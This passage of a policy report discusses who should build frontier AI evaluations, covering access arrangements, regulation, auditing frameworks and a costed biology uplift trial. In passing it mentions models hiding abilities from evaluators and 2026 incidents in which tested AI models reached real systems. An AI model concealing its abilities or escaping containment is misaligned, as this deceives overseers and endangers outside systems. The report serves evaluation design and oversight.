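Established evaluators could write the rules to suit themselves. Koivula and Tlaie would require a track record, which a new group can't have. A similar complaint from Adan and colleagues is that organisations that already had computing and access wrote most of AEF-1. Adan and colleagues found that none of the eight African evaluations they could compare with it documents all of its minimum conditions, and they doubt that many academic evaluations anywhere would. If a funder made AEF-1 a condition of payment, it could exclude a good university team because a company had given the team too little time.

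Accreditation should set different requirements for people who build evaluations and people who run them on unreleased models. Those who run them need good security and a clean conflict-of-interest record. Someone who writes Kiswahili questions about fraud mainly needs to know the language and the subject, and reviewing the finished questions would be a better way to judge their quality than checking for a certificate.

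### Getting access through a government

Governments could also help outside builders get access to models. CAISI and the UK institute already have arrangements with the leading companies, and a company may be more willing to share a model with a team that the government has vetted. The government could negotiate how long access lasts and which version of the model is shared, and do so once for several groups that couldn't get good terms alone.

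But the public bodies depend on the companies' goodwill too. The UK institute, like Apollo Research, had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week. If it insisted that three outside groups get access as well, a company could decide to share less with everyone.

A builder that got its access this way would also depend on the agency, and could become subject to a minister's influence instead of a company's. In the joint exercises, Kenya got access to the models through the institutes that led the exercises, and it has no documented right to repeat the tests or keep using the tools. A written agreement could prevent this dependence by letting each outside group run its own tests, keep them afterwards and publish without the agency's approval.

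The European Commission may soon be able to offer more access to models. The AI Act lets it evaluate them through an ordinary software connection and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Under draft rules that the Future of Life Institute (2026) reviewed in April, this would include the model's weights, the computers it runs on, and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The Commission would hold this power, so outside builders would benefit mainly if it let its contractors use the access for their tests.

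### Getting access through secure hardware

Because companies fear leaks, engineers have looked for ways to let evaluators study a model's internals without being able to copy it. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a layered design. The model would run on confidential-computing hardware, which protects data even during processing. Evaluators would use a standard interface that provides measurements of the model's internal activity but hides the weights. A final checkpoint would limit how much information could leave the system.

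This could help builders test for things that a model's answers don't reliably show, such as an ability it is hiding or dangerous knowledge that its maker has failed to remove. In principle, similar hardware could also keep a builder's private questions from the company, which would protect tests like SecureBio's.

The hardware is ready, but the interface exists only as a design. Someone has to build it and show that it works and doesn't leak. Even then, whoever defines the standard interface will decide what evaluators can measure. A builder with a new idea about how models hide their abilities might need a measurement that the interface doesn't provide, and would have to wait for someone to add it. If AI companies wrote the standard, they could leave out any measurements they found uncomfortable.

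Secure hardware also doesn't give evaluators more time when deadlines are short. Four days of access to a model's internals may even be less useful than four weeks of access to its answers, because internals take more work to study.

### What the rules require

According to NPR, no law requires an AI company to have outsiders evaluate its models. The closest thing to a requirement is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign it commit to independent external evaluations, including after a model is on the market, as long as they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but it helps a company show that it complies with the AI Act. *Frontier AI Auditing* reported in January 2026 that most developers had signed and that Meta and the Chinese companies hadn't.

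The code therefore affects who evaluates a model. It can also affect who builds the tests if outside evaluators bring their own, but it doesn't stop them from running the company's tests instead.

American proposals deal mostly with auditors. Illinois SB 315 concerns independent audits of large AI companies. An auditor may check whether a company ran the tests it promised without considering who should have built them. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, but it doesn't address who builds evaluations either. SB 813, another Californian bill from 2025, is more relevant. In its original form, it would let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would give certified companies some protection in lawsuits. An organisation that certifies models has to decide how to test them,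 so it might well build or commission evaluations. It would also have to attract companies that want a certificate, which could tempt it to make the tests easy.

In the White House accord of September 29, 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The pledge is voluntary and does not specify who should build the tests. A company could probably keep it by hiring one consulting firm to review tests that its own staff had built.

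Most other countries ask for even less. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions on AI. Ninety provide for self-assessment and only 30 allow for an independent third party; some allow either. Requirements for outside review usually come from financial supervision or data protection. For instance, the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates tells financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. That is a sensible check on a supplier, but it won't produce a new test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

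The EU code's exception for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator could become important in a field this small. Each evaluator that turns down a four-day test makes the exception easier to claim. Governments could make it harder to claim by funding more outside builders and publishing a list of those with the staff and security to test a new model.

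## How can one decide who should build a particular evaluation?

Governments already decide who checks aircraft, medical devices and company accounts, and they don't always choose the same kind of checker. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing systems, eight in the United States and one in the EU, to see when governments do the checking themselves and when they leave it to private auditors. Three of the five authors later helped write the Oxford memo on who should build AI evaluations, which adapts their framework, so the memo's agreement with the earlier study is weak evidence that either is right.

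### How other industries choose their auditors

Stein and colleagues divide an audit into three stages: developing it, collecting evidence, and judging the evidence. They find that public bodies do more of the work when an audit has high "criticality", which depends on four things:

- how uncertain the risk is
- how much harm an accident could do to outsiders
- how much it costs to verify a company's claims
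- how sensitive the information is that auditors need to see

None of these factors is easy to measure, so the paper uses rough proxies. It estimates uncertainty from the number of pages of international technical standards for the industry and the share of standards still in draft. It estimates verification cost from how invasive the tests are. Each industry gets a low, medium or high rating on each factor.

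Aircraft rate high on verification cost, because auditors have to visit sites and test under real conditions, and medium on uncertainty and harm to outsiders. Public bodies take part in all three stages. Radio devices rate low on uncertainty and harm to outsiders. Private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks the auditors. A public body would also struggle to test each radio device because there are so many different ones.

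Stein and colleagues describe radio audits as involving less sensitive information too, but their appendix rates both industries high on sensitivity. The radio entry repeats the aircraft entry's explanation, including a reference to avionics, so it may be a copying error.

They derive a three-step procedure from these cases. A government first asks how critical the audit is. If it is highly critical, independence matters most, so a public body or an auditor it appoints should do the audit. Otherwise efficiency matters more, so the government asks who has the staff, skills and access, or could get them quickly, and how many audits there will be. It then picks the type of auditor whose strengths fit those answers.

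For AI, they want public bodies directly involved in tests that concern national security, examine a model's internals or use sensitive information. Private firms under public oversight could handle most black-box tests, along with audits of a company's management and security.

The logic is much less helpful for deciding who should build a test, because Stein and colleagues expect every type of auditor, including the AI companies, to help develop AI audits. Their cases support this, since the regulator helped to write the standards even in the industries where governments did the least auditing, such as radio devices and accounting.

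Builders who lack access to a closed model can often develop a test on an openly available one and transfer it later. This should work for questions and marking guides, but less well for elicitation.

### Hundreds of public auditors

Stein and colleagues estimate that a country such as the United States could need hundreds of public staff for AI auditing. They divided the number of people who do similar work in other industries by each industry's revenue, then multiplied by $25 billion, their figure for the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024. Aviation had about 1,820 such staff for $63 billion of revenue, or 29 per billion, which comes to about 720 for AI.

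The answer depends heavily on which industry AI resembles:

| Industry used for comparison | Public staff needed for AI |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 100–200 |
| Radio devices | Fewer than 30 |

The study's scores don't show which row is right. On its scale from 1 to 3, which averages the criticality ratings with others such as market concentration, AI scores anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86. Power-grid cybersecurity scores 1.86 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66, so AI could rank below both or above both.

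Revenue is also a poor guide to the number of audits, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge. If AI companies doubled their revenue while releasing the same number of models, the number of auditors required under this method would also double.

They also asked 11 people from AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits how much work each type of audit would take. If the risks turned out to be high, the most demanding tests could each need 10 to 100 people for a month per model. That would occupy much of the UK institute's technical staff of just over 100.

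Both estimates cover only running audits and judging the results. A government that also wanted to build the tests would need more people, and the study gives no estimate of how many.

The main limit of Stein and colleagues' comparison is that it describes who audits each industry without measuring how well they do it. They assume that a system works when the auditor's strengths fit the industry's risks. But an agency may audit aircraft for historical or political reasons, and the comparison would look the same even if private firms could do the job better. The Gujarat pollution experiment is stronger evidence of how well auditors perform, because it changed their incentives and then checked their readings.

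### The memo's criteria

The Oxford memo directly addresses who should build evaluations. Thurnherr and colleagues announce nine criteria in the abstract but number only eight in the text, four about the risk and four about the method.

The builder needs expertise in the risk being evaluated, and that expertise may be rare. Public and private bodies can both develop it over time if they have the money. Evaluating some risks also requires classified information. Staff at private organisations can get security clearances, but Thurnherr and colleagues say that large-scale work with classified material is difficult for these organisations, and impossible with the most sensitive material.

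The third criterion is urgency. If a risk could plausibly cause harm soon and no adequate test exists, whoever can build one fastest should do it, even if that means several organisations working together. The fourth criterion is whether the builder has good reason to want the harm prevented. According to the memo, government should have a bigger role when a risk is serious and both companies and third parties have other incentives.

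The first criterion about method is access to the model. A builder needs more access when elicitation has to be adapted to a particular model, or when the company plans to release the model's weights, because attackers will then be able to train the model further. Weights can also leak, so the memo suggests sometimes testing a closed model as if its weights were going to be released. The builder must also be able to pay for experts, data and computing, and needs technical skills such as prompting or studying a model's internals. Finally, someone else should be able to verify that the test works, which is easier if the builder documents it well, follows existing standards or has other researchers replicate it.

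This list omits upkeep. Its cost criterion covers developing a test and the computing needed to run it, but not the repairs and replacements that FrontierMath and SWE-bench needed within about two years.

The memo describes two steps for choosing a builder. The first is to identify the capable candidates, those with the necessary skills, information, access and money. The second is to choose the most suitable of them, based on how quickly and efficiently they could build a good test and how independent they are. A builder with a conflict of interest can still be suitable if a public body would notice a bad test soon enough.

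This order is sensible because it stops a government from choosing the most independent organisation before checking whether that organisation can do the work. But capability depends on the deadline. A ministry without virologists can't do the work this month but might be able to in a year. Thurnherr and colleagues give no weights for the criteria and don't claim that the framework alone is enough for every decision.

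The memo also recommends public funding for third parties in two of its three worked examples. Some of its authors work at SecureBio and Apollo Research, which could apply for that funding.

### Detailed instructions for an advanced bioweapon

In the memo's first example, testers check whether a model can give detailed instructions for developing an advanced biological weapon. They would have close to white-box access and put a lot of effort into elicitation.

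The capability step excludes most universities and nonprofits, because the builder needs rare skills, extensive access to the model, and probably classified information. In the suitability step, independence is very important because the possible harm to outsiders is very large and there are few standard methods. The memo concludes that AI safety institutes and related public bodies are both capable and suitable.

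Governments may not have enough access to the model. The American centre's agreements allow classified testing, but that doesn't necessarily include studying the model's internals or training it further. The nearest public example of the elicitation needed is OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss-120b, for which OpenAI had both the model and the engineers. If a test also needs a government's intelligence about attackers, one may find at the first step that no single organisation is capable of building it alone.

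Stein and colleagues suggest that government officials, publicly appointed experts and senior staff from the AI company work as one team. The officials could keep control of the secret tasks and the threshold while the company's engineers worked on elicitation. But the engineers could still make too little effort, so the government would need someone able to recognise that.

A government doesn't need permission to train an open-weight model further, so the same public body might be able to build this test for one model but not another.

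### Black-box tests of hacking

Another example is testing whether AI can be misused for cyberattacks, where testers try to get harmful results from a model without seeing its internals. The memo rates both the skill required and the sensitivity of the information as medium. Many organisations are capable of building these evaluations, because plenty of people outside government understand computer security and builders need no special access.

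The suitability step is less clear-cut because the possible harm is large, how it could happen is uncertain, and there is little standardisation. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that governments fund several third parties, and perhaps also require AI companies to build some tests that others can verify.

Governments have since taken on more of this work themselves. The UK institute built its simulated networks in-house and hired a contractor for hacking research, while the US government ordered a classified benchmark. The institute's networks worked well enough that building in-house is a good alternative to the memo's recommendation.

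The American case shows a weakness in the framework. The memo recommends outside builders partly because most of the information needed isn't classified, but a government can rule them out in the framework's first step by classifying the whole test. An official should therefore ask which parts need secrecy before sorting the candidate builders.

The memo also has no criterion for harm caused by the test itself, as in the 2026 incidents in which AI models reached real systems. A university group could write excellent hacking tasks but lack the staff to contain an AI agent. Capability for this kind of test should include being able to contain the model, or having an arrangement with someone who can.

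### Biological help from public information

The remaining example is a human uplift study that tests whether a model could help someone develop a biological weapon using information that is already public. The memo says this requires biologists but little technical skill, and no classified information or extensive model access. It assumes the study would be relatively cheap to develop because it involves no long technical or iterative process.

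If the first step reveals few barriers, many builders could make the evaluation. For biosecurity, the possible harm is large and uncertain, and few people currently know how to build evaluations. The memo gives the same answer here as for hacking.

A laboratory trial published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, is a good check on these assumptions. Active Site, a research nonprofit, built it, and one of the paper's two senior authors was a METR researcher. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

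The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. For example, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, although this difference wasn't quite statistically significant either. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have been mildly harmful, useless or quite helpful, but a very large benefit looks unlikely for these models and users.

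Written tests had suggested more uplift from AI. Scale Labs, which took part in the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, reported that novices with AI beat trained experts on several benchmarks. A government that chose this cheaper kind of study could have reached a much more alarming conclusion.

### What the trial cost

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, according to a researcher who worked on it (METR, 2026). It also took four people more than a year of full-time work, including piloting the tasks, getting ethics approval and recruiting participants. By comparison, he estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and gives $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a large set of written biology questions.

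METR regards talent as a bigger obstacle than money, especially people who can run such an operation well. The memo's first step should therefore cover management as well as biology. A department with many virologists may not know how to supply and supervise 153 novices for eight weeks while keeping them in two separate groups.

Developing the trial also took more iteration than the memo assumed. Based on pilot work, the researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Both groups succeeded far less often, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The next version will need better estimates or more participants.

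Adding more people could be expensive. Under the trial's original statistical assumptions, the researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%. At the same average cost per participant, the trial would cost roughly $8.6 million, close to the American testing centre's reported annual budget of $10 million. The actual cost would probably be lower, because the researchers wouldn't have to design everything again.

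The memo may also understate the access required. The trial used models with their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off, and the researchers thank staff at the three AI companies for help with its design and operation. An outsider with ordinary accounts might instead have measured how often the filters blocked requests.

### Who paid for it

The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the study. The Forum's members are AI companies, and the finding of no significant benefit from AI suited them. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the ten-person advisory board that authorised publication. The researchers consulted the funders about the design but say that the funders had no authority over it.

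The trial's design gives better reasons to trust the result. The researchers registered their plan before the trial started and published their analysis code. An independent statistician assigned people to groups, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. If an AI company followed the same rules, its own trial would be more credible than most evaluations in system cards, though the company could still influence the result by giving participants poor training in how to use its model.

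That training matters because the results of an uplift study depend on how well participants use the model, as well as on the model itself. Participants got four hours of instruction in using language models, and 40% of those with access to AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse. Company staff might have trained them better. A funder could ask company staff to help with the instruction, but leave the main measure and the scoring to an outside group.

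The memo's recommendation to fund third parties is therefore still justified, even though some of its reasons are unsound. Requiring companies to build verifiable uplift studies is harder to justify, since repeating a trial like this one could cost millions.

### Old models by the time of publication

Participants worked in the laboratory from June 26 to August 22, 2025, and the results came out on February 18, 2026. METR counts four new frontier models released during the trial. The group with AI got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through, so it didn't have the same tools throughout. By publication, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex.

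A company deciding whether to release a model next month can't wait for a study like this. METR proposes running such trials perhaps twice a year, separately from release schedules, to check what scores on faster written tests mean in a laboratory. At the first trial's price, two a year would cost $3.8 million. METR suggests that AI companies could pool the money or that government institutes could run the trials.

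The results can still be useful when the models are old, because they give later trials a baseline for how often novices succeed without AI. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes its result as a snapshot and calls for regular repeats. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, experts and practised forecasters gave a notably narrower range of estimates of biological risk after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Some of that agreement may have come from participants copying each other.

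### Comparing the four approaches

The cases so far give at least one piece of evidence for each approach on capability, cost, legitimacy and speed:

| Builder | Capability | Cost | Legitimacy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government alone | The UK institute's simulated network distinguished between the best hacking models | £60 million a year for the whole institute | CAISI had no model to sell, but the White House stopped it from publishing | "The Last Ones" was ready for Mythos Preview; the US benchmark was due almost four months after the model's announcement |
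| Government with contractors | DSIT bought biology tests with tools that it said only FutureHouse could supply | £950,000 for a year of Deloitte's chemistry and biology work | DSIT can reject a poor question, but Meta bought 49% of Scale AI four months after its US agreement | Deloitte's contract took six months from the call for bids to signing |
| Third parties on grants | Active Site ran a demanding trial; 42% of FrontierMath's problems needed correction or removal | $1.9 million for Active Site's trial | Epoch AI published a 2% score for xAI, which had paid for the test, but OpenAI owned FrontierMath's problems | Active Site published six months after its trial ended |
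| AI companies | OpenAI could retrain gpt-oss-120b to help with dangerous requests | OpenAI used 93 engineers to review 1,699 coding tasks | OpenAI exposed faults in its own coding test, but criticised SWE-bench Pro after scoring badly on it | OpenAI needed no tender or outside permission, but took 18 months to drop a test it knew was probably contaminated |

The cost column can't be used to rank the approaches, because it lists an annual budget, a contract, a single trial and a number of engineers. The other columns have a similar problem. For example, Active Site was slow partly because laboratory work is slow, and a company would also have needed weeks. The table is more useful for finding out what can go wrong with a proposed builder than for choosing the best approach.

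### Changing the weights

Suppose an official wants to repeat the laboratory trial with a new model, and only two candidates remain after the capability step: the company that makes the model and a nonprofit that takes no money from AI companies. She scores each from 1 to 5, with 5 the best.

| Yardstick | AI company | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 3 | 3 |
| Independence | 1 | 4 |
| Speed | 4 | 2 |
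| **Total with equal weights** | **8** | **9** |
| **Total with independence doubled** | **9** | **13** |
| **Total with speed doubled** | **12** | **11** |

The cost scores are equal because both builders need a laboratory, staff and participants. The company is faster because it can start with an early version of its model, although the cells take just as long to grow for either builder. With equal weights, the nonprofit wins narrowly. Doubling the weight on independence gives it a clear lead, while doubling the weight on speed puts the company ahead by one point.

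These scores are illustrative, and another official could reasonably change them. Adding them up also lets a company's speed offset a serious conflict of interest. An official who finds that unacceptable could set a minimum for independence, as the memo does for capability, and compare only the candidates that meet it.

How much speed should matter depends partly on whether the company can undo a release. As METR points out, if a later trial finds a problem with a closed model, its maker can tighten the safeguards. A few months of extra risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely, so the official can wait for the more independent builder. If the company plans to publish the weights, she needs the result before release, so she would have to choose the faster builder or persuade the company to delay.

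Preparation can change the scores as well. If the nonprofit already had a laboratory, an approved plan and a list of volunteers, its speed score might rise from 2 to 3. It would then win by 13 to 12 even if speed counted double.
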